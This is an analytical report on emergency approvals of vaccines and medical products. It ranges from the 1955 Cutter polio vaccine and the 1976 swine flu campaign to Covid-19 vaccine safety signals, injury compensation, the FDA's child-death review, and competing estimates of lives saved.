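Polio paralysed about 21,000 Americans in 1952, and parents were desperate for a vaccine. Jonas Salk's vaccine used poliovirus killed with formaldehyde. A 1954 field trial of about 1.8 million children, one of the largest medical experiments ever run, showed that the vaccine worked. The government licensed it on 12 April 1955, within hours of the results being announced.

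Some vaccine from one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories in California, contained live virus that had survived the formaldehyde treatment. About 120,000 children received doses from the contaminated batches. Some 40,000 developed mild polio, 51 were left paralysed and 5 died. The children also infected other people, of whom 113 were paralysed and 5 died. Cutter withdrew its vaccine on 27 April, 15 days after the licence. In May the government briefly suspended all polio vaccination while it checked the factories and tightened its safety tests.

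The trial could not have prevented this, because it tested different batches. The problem arose in large-scale manufacturing. Cutter had found live virus in some earlier batches and discarded them, but federal rules did not require it to report them. Regulators saw only the records of the batches that had passed, which made the process look more reliable than it was.

### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

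In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of a flu virus related to one found in pigs. Scientists feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. President Ford announced in March that the government would vaccinate the whole population, and the programme began on 1 October. Trials in several thousand people had already tested doses and checked for common side effects. Insurers had refused to cover the manufacturers, so Congress made the federal government responsible for claims.

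About 45 million people were vaccinated in ten weeks, but the pandemic never came. Doctors began reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves and causes weakness or paralysis. Most patients recover, but some die. The government stopped the programme on 16 December. Investigators later estimated that the vaccine had caused roughly one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 cases. Later reviews generally accepted the link, though nobody has established how the vaccine caused the disorder.

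A longer trial would hardly have helped. With 5,000 vaccinated volunteers, the chance of seeing at least one case of a 1-in-100,000 harm is about 5%. The more avoidable mistake was to continue the program when the virus did not spread beyond Fort Dix. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who studied the episode for the health secretary, criticized officials for treating making the vaccine and using it as a single decision. The government could have made the doses, stored them, and waited for signs of an outbreak. At-risk manufacturing in 2020 kept the two decisions separate, because the doses stayed in storage until the FDA had seen the trial results.

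### Vaccines approved before phase 3 results

Russia, China and India skipped a stage of testing more openly than the United States did. Russia registered Sputnik V, a viral-vector vaccine, on 11 August 2020 after tests in 76 people. In June, China allowed its armed forces to use a vaccine from the company CanSino, and in July it began giving other vaccines to groups such as health workers and border staff. India authorized Covaxin, which contains killed coronavirus, on 3 January 2021, while its phase 3 trial was still running. National prestige and the wish for a home-grown vaccine added to the pressure from the disease.

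| Vaccine | First permission | Phase 3 results published | Efficacy against symptomatic disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| CanSino (China) | June 2020, military | December 2021 | 58% |
| Sinopharm, Beijing (China) | July 2020, selected groups | May 2021 | 78% |
| Sinovac (China) | July 2020, selected groups | April to July 2021 | 51% in Brazil, 84% in Turkey |
| Sputnik V (Russia) | August 2020 | February 2021 | 92% |
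| Covaxin (India) | January 2021 | November 2021 | 78% |

All five met the FDA's 50% threshold, though Sinovac's vaccine barely did in Brazil. The trials counted cases differently and enrolled different populations, so the table does not reliably rank the vaccines. Outside scientists questioned inconsistencies in the Sputnik V data. The World Health Organization suspended its review of the vaccine in September 2021 after finding manufacturing problems at a Russian plant.

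The good results do not show that it was safe to skip phase 3. An mRNA vaccine from the German company CureVac also produced promising early data, but its phase 3 trial in 2021 found only 48% efficacy. A government that had approved it on the early results would have given millions of people a weak vaccine when better ones were becoming available. Russian and Indian officials could not have known in advance whether their vaccines would be as effective as Moderna's or as weak as CureVac's.

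India kept some safeguards when it authorized the Covaxin vaccine in "clinical trial mode". Early recipients had to give written consent, and health workers followed them up. This follow-up had no placebo group, so it could reveal some side effects but not measure efficacy well. The phase 3 trial also continued, so India eventually learned how well the vaccine worked.

### What the failures have in common

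| Case | Main pressure | Evidence at the time | Decision | Outcome | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus tests, 2020 | Urgent need for testing | Limited data on the CDC's test | Require an EUA for every other test | Weeks of scarce testing | 25 days |
| Antibody tests, 2020 | Overworked reviewers, demand for data | Developers' own validation | Waive review | Many poor tests on sale | 7 weeks |
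| Hydroxychloroquine, 2020 | No proven treatment, presidential support | Cell studies, small patient reports | Authorize for hospital patients | No benefit, some risk | 11 weeks |
| Plasma, 2020 | Political attacks on the FDA | Patient data with no untreated group | Authorize for all hospital patients | Useful only for some | Over 5 months |
| Cutter vaccine, 1955 | Fear of polio | Very large trial, weak batch checks | License within hours | 164 people paralysed, 10 deaths | 15 days |
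| Swine flu vaccine, 1976 | Fear of a pandemic | Short trials, one small outbreak | Vaccinate everyone | About 450 extra cases of Guillain-Barré | 11 weeks |
| Early foreign vaccines, 2020–21 | Disease, national prestige | Phase 1 and 2 trials | Allow use before phase 3 results | Later trials mostly favourable | No reversal |

Haste did damage when it removed a particular check. The CDC did not keep two laboratory jobs separate or complete quality control on its test, and the polio vaccine was released without a close look at how reliably the factories killed the virus. Speed alone explains little about these failures. The FDA's one-day review of the CDC's test did not contaminate the kit, and the agency's slowness over other tests also did harm. The RECOVERY trial was very fast, and it produced better evidence than months of ordinary treatment in the United States.

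Political pressure was strongest over hydroxychloroquine and plasma, but it had little to do with the decision to waive review of antibody tests. The White House also pressed the FDA over its vaccine standard in the autumn of 2020, but the FDA kept it. The agency had told vaccine companies in advance what a successful trial would look like. It had set no comparable threshold for plasma, which made it much easier to argue that the existing data were good enough.

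The lack of controlled trials best explains the mistakes about whether a treatment works, because nobody can tell from treated patients alone how many would have recovered anyway. However, a trial of the product does not protect people from a badly made batch or a very rare side effect, as the events of 1955 and 1976 showed.

A duty to collect data is useful only if somebody can enforce it and the data allow a comparison. Hospitals mostly ignored the reporting requirement in the hydroxychloroquine authorization. Sachs and colleagues explain that such duties are hard to impose on old drugs and plasma. A company with a new vaccine has a reason to finish its trial because it wants full approval, but many firms make hydroxychloroquine and many hospitals and blood banks handle plasma, so no single company has the same incentive. They suggest that governments pay for trials in an emergency and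 state beforehand what evidence would lead them to expand or revoke an authorization.

How quickly mistakes were corrected depended largely on whether anyone was already collecting the relevant data. The RECOVERY trial was testing hydroxychloroquine in randomly assigned patients while American hospitals were giving it under the EUA, so the trial produced a clear answer by early June. The National Cancer Institute could test antibody kits directly. In the 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign, doctors' reports revealed cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome within weeks, but the convalescent plasma programme treated tens of thousands of people without showing whether it helped them.

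### The problem with learning from famous failures

These cases are well known because something went wrong or because people argued about them, so they are a poor sample of emergency decisions. Suppose a government makes 100 such decisions, 80 of them under political pressure. If 8 of those 80 fail, and 2 of the other 20 fail, the failure rate is 10% in both groups, so the pressure made no difference. But someone who studied only the 10 failures might think political pressure caused them, because it was present in 8.

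Calculating the real rates would require a complete list of emergency decisions, including those that worked and drew little attention. The FDA issued 320 EUAs for Covid-19 tests in the first year of the pandemic, and few became controversial. The figures on antibody tests come closest to a failure rate because the cancer institute examined a whole group of products. Even these may be unrepresentative, because the FDA sent it tests that were already on sale without review or that needed more data.

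A list of famous cases will also tend to include too many products released too early and too few released too late, because the harm from delay is harder to trace. Doctors could identify the children paralysed by Cutter's vaccine, but nobody can name the people who caught Covid-19 because a laboratory had to wait for permission to test. The list will miss bad treatments that nobody tested properly, too, since hydroxychloroquine became a famous mistake partly because a good trial showed it didn't work.

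## Rare harms found after release

The Covid-19 vaccine trials were too small to find a harm that affects one person in 100,000, so the CDC and the FDA had to look for rare harms while millions of people were getting vaccinated. They found three that changed how doctors used the vaccines: severe allergic reactions, inflammation of the heart, and blood clots combined with a low platelet count.

### How the surveillance systems worked

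The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) takes reports from anyone, and the Covid-19 EUAs required health workers to report every serious illness or death that followed a dose, whether or not they suspected the vaccine. VAERS therefore picks up unusual events quickly, but it has no comparison group and no reliable count of the people vaccinated. Reports can be incomplete or wrong, and publicity changes how many people send them. FDA staff described these limits in a memo that Senator Ron Johnson (2026), who chairs a Senate investigations subcommittee, published with a letter to the health secretary.

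Johnson argues in the same letter that the number of reports, including 39,077 deaths worldwide by March 2026, should have caused alarm. The total is weaker evidence than it seems, because about 1% of Americans die each year. Among 200 million vaccinated people, about 38,000 would die in any given week even if the vaccine had no effect. Investigators need to know whether more people died than expected, and they can't determine that from VAERS alone.

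The Vaccine Safety Datalink links the vaccination and medical records of roughly 12 million patients of large health-care organizations. Each week in 2021, researchers used it to compare people who had just had a dose with similar people whose dose was several weeks old. But only about half a million of these patients received the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, too few to reveal a harm that affects three or four people in a million.

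The CDC also ran v-safe, which sent short health surveys to the phones of people who signed up. It showed how many of them had fevers or missed work, but people chose whether to join and keep answering, and the surveys could not confirm a diagnosis.

FDA analysts searched VAERS by computer for illnesses that made up an unusually large share of one vaccine's reports. This method can miss a harm that two similar vaccines both cause, because both sets of reports raise the share that counts as normal. In March 2021, Ana Szarfman, an FDA data-mining expert, warned senior officials about this problem, which is called masking. According to Johnson, a newer method revealed about 25 hidden signals, including sudden cardiac death and Bell's palsy. In a second letter, Johnson (2026) added that officials kept the old method and told Szarfman to stop.

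If that account is right, the officials made a poor decision, since checking the signals would have taken little effort. But a signal of this kind is only a reason to look further. One signal on the list was pulmonary infarction, which usually results from a clot in the lung. The FDA memo cites several large population studies that found no link between mRNA vaccines and such clots.

### Severe allergic reactions

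Two British health workers had severe allergic reactions on 8 December 2020, the first day of the country's vaccination campaign, and Britain's regulator issued a warning the next day. When the FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December, it told clinics to keep emergency treatment ready and not to vaccinate anyone with a known severe allergy to an ingredient. The CDC advised clinics to watch everyone for 15 minutes after the injection, and people with a history of severe allergic reactions for 30.

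By 23 December 2020, the CDC had confirmed 21 cases of anaphylaxis in the United States after 1.9 million first doses of Pfizer's vaccine, or 11 per million. Nineteen of the patients were women. The Vaccine Safety Datalink later put the rate at about 5 per million doses for each of the two mRNA vaccines. Most reactions began within minutes, and doctors could treat them with adrenaline.

### Heart inflammation after mRNA vaccines

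Myocarditis is inflammation of the heart muscle, and pericarditis is inflammation of the sac around the heart. Both have many causes, so a few cases after vaccination are weak evidence that the vaccine caused them. According to *I'm saving this for when we get into a courtroom*, a timeline by Nass, a critic of the vaccines, Israeli officials privately warned the CDC on 28 February 2021 of a large number of cases, particularly in young people. The FDA added a warning to the vaccines' fact sheets on 25 June, 117 days later.

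Meanwhile, on 10 May, the FDA had authorized Pfizer's vaccine for ages 12 to 15. For more than six weeks, parents deciding whether to vaccinate these children had no official warning in the fact sheet. Johnson's subcommittee concluded in 2025 that officials had played down the danger. The risk was hard to assess because few young men had been eligible for a vaccine in the first months. Even so, the CDC could have told doctors in March what Israel was seeing and how uncertain it was.

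The risk depends heavily on age, sex, dose and brand. The table draws on two reviews, *SARS-CoV-2 Related Myocarditis* and *Myocarditis associated with COVID-19 vaccination*, and on a CDC report, *Safety Monitoring of COVID-19 Vaccine Booster Doses Among Adults*. The American figures come from VAERS and may be too low. The European figures come from national health records and include only cases above the expected number.

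| Group | Dose | Cases per million |
|---|---|---|
| US men under 30 | Second mRNA dose | 40 |
| US women under 30 | Second mRNA dose | 4.2 |
| US men 30 and over | Second mRNA dose | 2.4 |
| US women 30 and over | Second mRNA dose | 1.0 |
| US boys of about 16 | Second Pfizer dose | 106 |
| Under 30, France and Nordic countries | Second Pfizer dose | 26 and 57 extra |
| Under 30, France and Nordic countries | Second Moderna dose | 130 and 190 extra |
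| US men aged 18–24 | Pfizer and Moderna boosters | 4.1 and 8.7 |

Israel's health ministry actively searched for myocarditis cases and found 136 after the second dose among about 5.1 million people, according to the review *Rare Heterogeneous Adverse Events Associated with mRNA-Based COVID-19 Vaccines*. Men and boys made up 91% of the cases. Males aged 16 to 19 had 13.6 times the usual number of cases.

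Most patients who develop myocarditis after Covid-19 vaccination recover. CIDRAP's *Manufacturing a scandal*, an opinion article by the physician Jake Scott, brings together several large follow-up studies. In France, none of 558 people hospitalized for myocarditis after vaccination died in hospital, and 0.2% died over the next 18 months, compared with 1.3% of patients whose myocarditis followed a Covid-19 infection. In South Korea, 184 of 3.7 million vaccinated adolescents had confirmed heart inflammation, of whom 20 had severe cases and none died. An American study of 333 young patients also found no deaths from heart disease, but 60% of those who had a follow-up scan still showed signs of damage or inflammation. Nobody yet knows how much this will affect their health when they are older.

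### Blood clots and the Johnson & Johnson pause

European doctors noticed the clotting disorder in March 2021, in people who had recently had AstraZeneca's vaccine. The clots often formed in veins that drain the brain. The patients also had too few platelets, the cell fragments that help blood clot, although a shortage normally causes bleeding. Denmark suspended the vaccine on 11 March, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) found a possible link on 7 April.

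British regulators had counted 416 cases by September, after about 49 million doses. The rate was 14.9 per million first doses and 1.9 per million second doses, and 17% of the patients died, according to the review *Thrombotic and Thromboembolic Complications After Vaccination Against COVID-19*. People under 50 had roughly twice the risk of older people after a first dose. Because the youngest adults were also in the least danger from Covid-19, Britain began offering them other vaccines in April.

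AstraZeneca's vaccine never came into use in the United States, but Johnson & Johnson's was based on similar technology. On 13 April, the CDC and the FDA recommended pausing its use after six cases of brain clots with low platelets (Shay, Gee and colleagues, 2021, *Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*). This was 45 days after the vaccine's authorization, and *Thrombotic events and COVID-19 vaccines* reports that about 7 million Americans had received it by then. Six cases were enough to prompt the pause because the combination is so rare that doctors would expect almost none by chance. American officials also knew what to look for from the European reports.

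The pause lasted ten days. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) reports that the CDC knew of 15 cases by the end of it, all in women. The rate was 7.0 per million doses in women aged 18 to 49 and 0.9 per million in older women. The agencies used the pause to tell doctors to avoid heparin, a common clot treatment that could make this disorder worse, and then let vaccination resume with a warning.

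The early information was incomplete. The CDC's *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* reports that 54 people vaccinated by the end of August 2021 developed the disorder. Thirty-nine of them were vaccinated before the pause, so the true rate in that period was about 5.6 per million, several times what the first six cases suggested. Some of the 39 fell ill or came to the CDC's attention only later, and the final count also included clots outside the brain. Nearly a third of the 54 people were men.

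After the pause there were 15 cases in roughly 7 million doses, or about 2 per million. The warning may have helped by steering younger women towards other vaccines. By June 2022 the United States had confirmed 60 cases and 9 deaths among more than 17 million recipients, according to *Activation of coagulation and proinflammatory pathways in thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome*.

### Whether an ordinary review would have found them

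All three harms begin soon after a dose, so a review of normal length would probably have missed them too. The table shows the chance of seeing at least one case in a trial about the size of Pfizer's. The rate for heart inflammation comes from a review in *A Pharmacoepidemiological Study of Myocarditis and Pericarditis Following the First Dose*.

| Harm | Usual onset | Rate per million doses | Chance of at least one case among 20,000 vaccinated volunteers |
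|---|---|---|---|
| Severe allergic reaction, mRNA vaccines | Minutes | 5 | 10% |
| Heart inflammation, second mRNA dose | Within about a week | 12.6 | 22% |
| Clots with low platelets, Johnson & Johnson | 4 to 30 days | 3.5 | 7% |

One volunteer in Johnson & Johnson's trial, a 25-year-old man, developed a brain clot with low platelets. The company paused the trial in October 2020, and investigators decided that the vaccine probably had not caused the clot. Doctors found the disorder's characteristic antibodies in his blood only after the disorder had a name. One case among about 22,000 vaccinated people was not enough for anyone to recognize a new disease.

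Heart inflammation in boys is a harder case. Pfizer's adolescent trial vaccinated only about 1,100 children aged 12 to 15. Researchers would have needed some 28,000 boys of about 16 to have a 95% chance of seeing one case, and companies do not normally run adolescent trials that large. But a slower programme might have tested longer gaps between doses. Pfizer chose three weeks, which gave quick results, and later Canadian data linked short gaps to more heart inflammation. In 2022 the CDC advised that eight weeks might be better for some people, especially males aged 12 to 39. Rushing may therefore have made this harm more common, even though a longer review would not have detected it.

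A country that waits can also learn from others, but only if another country goes first. If the FDA had taken six more weeks to review Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, it would have known about the European clots before the first American injection.

No large harm that develops slowly has appeared so far. A French study published in December 2025 followed 28 million adults for almost four years and found that vaccinated people were 25% less likely to die of any cause. They were probably healthier to begin with, so the vaccine does not explain the whole difference, but the result makes a large hidden toll unlikely. The largest search for rare harms, by the Global Vaccine Data Network in 2024, covered 99 million vaccinated people in eight countries. It confirmed the heart inflammation and the brain clots, along with extra cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome after AstraZeneca's vaccine. It also found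 a possible link between Moderna's vaccine and a rare inflammation of the brain and spinal cord, based on only seven cases.

### Compensation for people who were injured

Americans injured by most routine vaccines can go to a federal vaccine court (CBS News, *Vaccine court*, 2026). People injured by a Covid-19 vaccine must generally apply instead to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, the fund set up under the PREP Act.

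| | Vaccine court | Covid-19 fund |
|---|---|---|
| **Time to file** | Three years from the first symptoms | One year from vaccination |
| **Who decides** | Judicial officers called special masters | Health department staff |
| **Appeal to a court** | Yes | No |
| **Lawyers' fees** | Usually paid | Not paid |
| **Pain and suffering** | Up to $250,000 | Nothing |

By mid-2025 the fund had received about 14,000 claims over Covid-19 products and had paid only a few dozen, mostly a few thousand dollars each. Many claims concern illnesses that the vaccines probably did not cause, so the low payment rate does not by itself show unfairness. The rules are harder to defend, because a claimant has to prove that a new product caused the injury, and the research needed to prove it may take longer than the year allowed for filing. People who accepted a vaccine on less evidence than usual, partly to protect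 others, also get worse terms than people injured by an old, well-understood one.

The vaccine court can hear Covid-19 vaccine claims only if Congress taxes the vaccines to help fund compensation and the health department adds them to the court's list. The court still did not cover them when CBS News published *Why the COVID vaccine isn't part of an injury compensation court*. Dorit Reiss, a law professor, calls for reform in CIDRAP's *It's time to fix vaccine injury compensation*. The court has few special masters and a long backlog, so adding thousands of claims would help little unless Congress also expanded it.

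### From emergency use to full approval

Pfizer's vaccine received full approval for people aged 16 and over on 23 August 2021, about eight months after its EUA. Moderna's received full approval for adults in January 2022. Younger children continued to receive both vaccines under EUAs, which the FDA extended to babies from six months old in June 2022. The FDA restricted Johnson & Johnson's vaccine in May 2022 because of the clots and revoked its EUA in June 2023 at the company's request. The European Union's authorizations for the AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines ended in 2024, according to a note EMA later added to its *COVID-19 vaccines safety update* (2022).

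On 27 August 2025 the FDA ended the remaining vaccine EUAs, more than two years after the public health emergency expired. It also limited that season's approvals to people aged 65 and over and younger people with a condition that raises their risk. Pfizer's vaccine was no longer authorized for children under five. The FDA's leaders argued mainly that nobody had shown that further doses benefit healthy younger people, not that a new harm had been discovered.

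The limits remained in August 2026, when the FDA approved updated vaccines. *FDA approves updated COVID vaccines* (ABC News, 2026) reports that people under 65 can get the vaccines only if they have an underlying condition, with Moderna's available from six months of age and Pfizer's from five years. The CDC had not yet recommended them at the end of that month (Dillinger, 2026, *FDA approves updated COVID-19 vaccines*).

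The FDA expanded the heart warning on the mRNA vaccines' labels in June 2025. The new text highlighted males aged 12 to 24 and gave their rate as about 27 cases per million doses, or 1 in 37,000. This is well below the rates for young men in 2021, perhaps because most later recipients got a single dose long after their previous one.

### The FDA's claims about deaths in children

In September 2025 news organizations reported that health officials planned to link about 25 children's deaths to the vaccines (*US officials reportedly preparing to link 25 child deaths to COVID-19 vaccines*, 2025). On 28 November Vinay Prasad, then head of the FDA centre responsible for vaccines, told staff in a memo that "at least 10 children have died after and because of" Covid-19 vaccination. He called this count conservative and used it to justify stricter rules for approving vaccines in general.

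The memo contained no clinical details. Twelve former FDA commissioners called it "a threat to evidence-based vaccine policy and public health security", according to KFF Health News' *Inside the FDA’s Vaccine Uproar*. CIDRAP's *Former FDA heads, Sen Cassidy push back on FDA official’s claim* reports that they criticised Prasad for not explaining how reviewers reached their new judgement or why ten deaths would justify rewriting vaccine regulation. In a letter to the FDA, Democrats on the House Energy and Commerce Committee pointed out that Prasad's next sentence described some of the links as only "possible" (House Energy and Commerce Democrats, 2025).

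The evidence became public in May 2026, when Johnson released the staff memo, dated 5 December 2025. FDA medical officers had used a World Health Organization scale to assess all 96 American reports of someone under 18 dying after a Covid-19 vaccine.

| Link to the vaccine | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Certain | 0 |
| Probable | 2 |
| Possible | 5 |
| Unlikely | 62 |
| Impossible to assess | 27 |

"Possible" means another cause may be equally likely. All seven children in the probable and possible groups had received Pfizer's vaccine in 2021 or 2022. They were 7 to 16 years old, five were boys, and five had myocarditis. Some had heart tissue with traces of parvovirus B19, a common virus that can cause myocarditis but is also found in healthy hearts.

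Prasad's claim went further than this evidence allows. In November the staff had classified ten deaths as probably or possibly caused by the vaccine, although some had another plausible explanation. By 5 December they had moved three of the ten to weaker categories. James Gill, a pathologist, thinks the staff gave too much weight to the virus as a possible cause, because the damage it does looks different under a microscope. The Western Journal (2026), a conservative news site, carried his criticism.

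Taking much comfort from the zero would be just as wrong. BioSpace's *FDA's own report shows no child deaths definitively caused by COVID vaccination* (2026) has an accurate headline, but the scale reserves "certain" for cases that meet tests a death after a single injection can hardly meet, such as a suitable response when the patient stops taking the drug. The vaccine probably killed at least a very small number of children. The FDA staff warned that their data could not be used to calculate a rate, though companies had distributed about 138 million doses in the United States for children under 12 alone.

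Scott rejects Prasad's account but agrees with the staff's main recommendation, to add "myocarditis with fatal outcomes" to the labels of all mRNA vaccines. The staff planned to present it at an internal meeting on 11 December 2025. In June 2026 Johnson was still asking the FDA whether that meeting had taken place, and the agency had not acted on the recommendation by late October, according to *COVID coverup*, an article on the partisan site WorldNetDaily (Thacker, 2026).

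## Estimates of lives saved and surveys of willingness to be vaccinated

The Covid-19 vaccines saved far more people than they killed, but the two best-known estimates of lives saved differ almost eightfold. Researchers cannot count averted deaths directly, so they model how the pandemic might have gone without vaccines. The value of releasing a vaccine quickly also depends partly on whether emergency authorization makes people less willing to take it.

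### The two main estimates

Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, modelled the spread of the virus in 185 countries and territories, excluding China. They fitted the model to the deaths each country reported, then ran it again without vaccines. They estimated from the difference that vaccines averted 14.4 million deaths between 8 December 2020 and 8 December 2021. Many countries fail to record a large share of their Covid-19 deaths, so the researchers also fitted the model to excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the normal number. This raised the estimate to 19.8 million deaths averted, or 63% of the deaths the model predicted without vaccines.

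Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues, in *Global estimates of lives and life-years saved*, arrived at only 2.5 million, although they covered almost three more years. Their method is much simpler. They divided the world's population by age and, for each group, multiplied four numbers:

lives saved = people vaccinated × share who would have caught the virus × share of those infected who would have died × effectiveness against death

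For a million people over 70 who lived at home and got a vaccine before ever catching the virus, the estimated number of lives saved before the Omicron variant appeared in late 2021 is 1,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.018 × 0.75, or 2,700.

| | Watson and colleagues | Ioannidis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Period** | December 2020 to December 2021 | Start of vaccination to October 2024 |
| **Deaths averted** | 14.4 million or 19.8 million | 2.5 million (1.4 to 4.0 million) |
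| **Doses per death averted** | About 385 or 280 | 5,400 |
| **Infections without vaccines** | As many as the model produces at each country's actual level of contact | 20% of vaccinated people before Omicron, everyone afterwards |
| **Who got vaccines first** | People at high risk, then the oldest | Same coverage at every age from 30 up before Omicron |
| **Protection of other people** | Included | Left out |

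### Why the estimates differ

The two estimates differ by more than their totals suggest, because Ioannidis and colleagues place 57% of the lives saved in the Omicron period. That leaves about 1.1 million for roughly the year that Watson and colleagues studied, a thirteenth of even the lower Watson figure.

The estimate of lives saved depends heavily on how people would have behaved without vaccines. In mid-2021, countries such as Britain lifted restrictions because most adults had received a vaccine. Watson and colleagues remove the vaccines from their model but still lift the restrictions, so the virus spreads through an unprotected population that is mixing freely. Few governments would have allowed that. Without vaccines, they would probably have kept businesses and schools closed for longer, so some of the benefit that the model counts as lives saved was instead an earlier return to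 normal life. The model's narrow margins of error do not include this uncertainty, because every run makes the same assumption.

Behaviour cannot explain the whole gap, though. The method used by Ioannidis and colleagues would give only about 5.4 million lives saved before Omicron even if every vaccinated person would otherwise have caught the virus in that period, five times the share they assume. They think Watson and colleagues set the death rate among infected people too high, especially for the elderly, and relied on early measurements of vaccine effectiveness that did not last.

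Ioannidis and colleagues assume that a 75-year-old was no more likely than a 35-year-old to get a vaccine before catching the virus, but most countries vaccinated older people first. Their calculation also uses world averages, which leaves out the fact that rich countries had both the oldest populations and the most doses. Both simplifications probably make their estimate of lives saved too low.

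Regional studies also suggest that Ioannidis and colleagues' global estimate of 2.5 million deaths averted is low. *Evaluation of Effectiveness of Global COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign* found more than 1.5 million deaths averted in just 12 countries by mid-November 2021. Ioannidis and colleagues themselves cite estimates of 1.6 million for 34 European countries and territories up to March 2023 and 1.2 million for Latin America and the Caribbean up to May 2022, which together exceed their global total. These studies are also models and could share some of the same upward errors. The 19.8 million estimate is best read as the number of deaths that vaccines prevented given that countries had already decided to reopen.

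The two teams agree more closely on who benefits. In the lower estimate, people aged 60 and over account for 90% of the lives saved and people under 30 for less than 0.1%. If the under-30s received a sixth of all doses, it took about 100,000 doses to prevent one death among them. Ioannidis and colleagues also estimated very roughly that the vaccines caused about 20,000 deaths worldwide, including 15,000 among extremely frail nursing-home residents. The total is less than 1% of the lives saved, but they warn that the balance could be much closer, or reversed, in the groups most prone to a particular harm.

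### What earlier vaccination was worth

D'Souza and colleagues cite an estimate that vaccination averted 235,000 deaths and 1.6 million hospitalizations in the United States in its first ten months. They value each death averted at $11.3 million, a federal figure for the "value of a statistical life". Economists derive such figures from what people will pay, or give up in wages, to slightly reduce their risk of dying. At that value, averting the deaths alone was worth $2.7 trillion, about 90 times the highest estimate of what Operation Warp Speed cost.

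No study in this literature measures what one month of earlier vaccination was worth, but the published figures allow three rough answers.

| Basis for the estimate | Value of one month |
|---|---|
| All US harm from the pandemic, at $26 billion a day | About $780 billion |
| Average value of US deaths averted in the first ten months | About $270 billion |
| Factory capacity available three months sooner, worth $390 billion | About $130 billion |

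The first figure is an upper bound, because getting a vaccine a month sooner does not shorten the pandemic by a full month. On the lowest figure, a $30 billion programme would pay for itself if it brought vaccination forward by one week. Operation Warp Speed very likely did that, even though Pfizer might have obtained authorization almost as early without it.

Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues (2026), in *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year*, put the worldwide cost of developing and delivering the vaccines at $79.4 billion and the benefits at $6.4 trillion to $64 trillion, depending on how they value health. They use the Watson model to derive a figure of 353 million years of life gained. Ioannidis and colleagues get 14.8 million, partly because they assume that people who died of Covid-19 would otherwise have had only half the remaining life expectancy of others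 their age. Reducing the $6.4 trillion in the same proportion leaves about $270 billion, more than three times the cost, so the case for paying for speed holds even on the most sceptical of the main estimates, though this calculation ignores spending after 2021.

The date a vaccine became available also mattered little in countries that had no doses. Watson and colleagues estimate that 599,000 more people would have lived if every country had fully vaccinated 40% of its eligible population by the end of 2021, as the World Health Organization wanted. About 200,000 of them would have been in low-income countries, where vaccines had saved only 180,000 people.

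### How many lives depended on shortened review

Shortened review did not save all of these lives, though people sometimes credit it with them. The global totals are the wrong measure of its effect because they include lives saved by vaccines that the FDA never authorized. Even the U.S. effect should be measured against what would have happened if the same vaccines had arrived later.

The full approvals were based on six months or more of data, according to *Building Vaccine Readiness for Future Pandemics*. Waiting for that much data, instead of the two months used for the EUAs, would have delayed the vaccines by at least four months. Pfizer's full approval came eight months after its EUA, but the company and the FDA might have moved faster if the vaccine had been unavailable in the meantime.

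The effect of a four-month delay depends on how the 235,000 American deaths averted were spread over the ten months. If they were spread evenly, the delay would have led to 94,000 more deaths, and the vaccines would still have saved 141,000 people. A monthly benefit that grew steadily as more people got their doses is more realistic, because few people had a vaccine in January 2021. The total would then grow with the square of the time elapsed, so a programme with six months to run instead of ten would save (6 ÷ 10)², or 36%, as many lives, which is about 85,000.

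| Delay | Lives lost if the monthly benefit was constant | Lives lost if it grew steadily |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 94,000 (40%) | 150,000 (64%) |
| 8 months | 188,000 (80%) | 226,000 (96%) |

These figures count only deaths up to the autumn of 2021. Manufacturers would have kept stockpiling doses during a delay, so vaccination could have begun at a faster pace and the loss would have been smaller. A delayed vaccine would still have saved many people from later waves, so the lowered standard accounts for a smaller share of all the lives saved up to 2024.

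Overlapping the steps mattered even more. On the Pentagon's typical schedule of 73 months, a vaccine started in January 2020 would have arrived in 2026, too late to save any of the 235,000. Overlapped review and the EUA were both necessary, as were earlier research and a fast-spreading virus, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit. It would therefore be wrong to credit overlapped review with all 235,000 lives and the EUA with 94,000 more.

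### Whether emergency authorization put people off

In 2020 many Americans disliked the idea of a hurried vaccine. *Confidence and Receptivity for COVID-19 Vaccines*, a review of polls from that year, reports that 75% in one poll worried about the safety of fast-tracking and 64% in another preferred full testing even if it meant delay. The answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. In another American survey, 59% agreed that giving more people access outweighed the risks of an accelerated process.

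People who trusted the process were more willing to get the vaccine. *Perceptions of the safety, development, and approval process* surveyed 645 people in Central Texas, of whom 41% agreed that the EUA process was transparent. Of those who agreed, 92% planned to get a vaccine, compared with 73% of those who were neutral. This difference does not show that doubts about the process changed anyone's mind, because people who already distrust vaccines will probably distrust the process too.

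Conjoint experiments can separate the two. In these experiments, people judge invented products whose features the researchers vary at random, which reveals how much each feature matters. Kreps, Prasad and colleagues (2020), in *Factors Associated With US Adults' Likelihood of Accepting COVID-19 Vaccination*, showed 1,971 American adults five pairs of hypothetical vaccines in July 2020. Kreps, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021), in *Public attitudes toward COVID-19 vaccination*, later asked 1,096 adults whether they would take each of seven vaccines. Both studies used an online panel that resembled the US population but was not a random sample.

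| Change in the hypothetical vaccine | July 2020 survey | Later survey |
|---|---|---|
| EUA instead of full approval | −3 points | −7 points |
| 90% efficacy instead of 50% | +16 | +20 |
| Severe side effects in 1 in 1,000,000 instead of 1 in 10,000 | +7 | Not tested |
| Mild side effects in 1 in 2 instead of 1 in 10 | Not tested | −5 |
| Made in China instead of the United States | −13 | Not tested |
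| CDC recommends it instead of Trump | +9 | Not tested |

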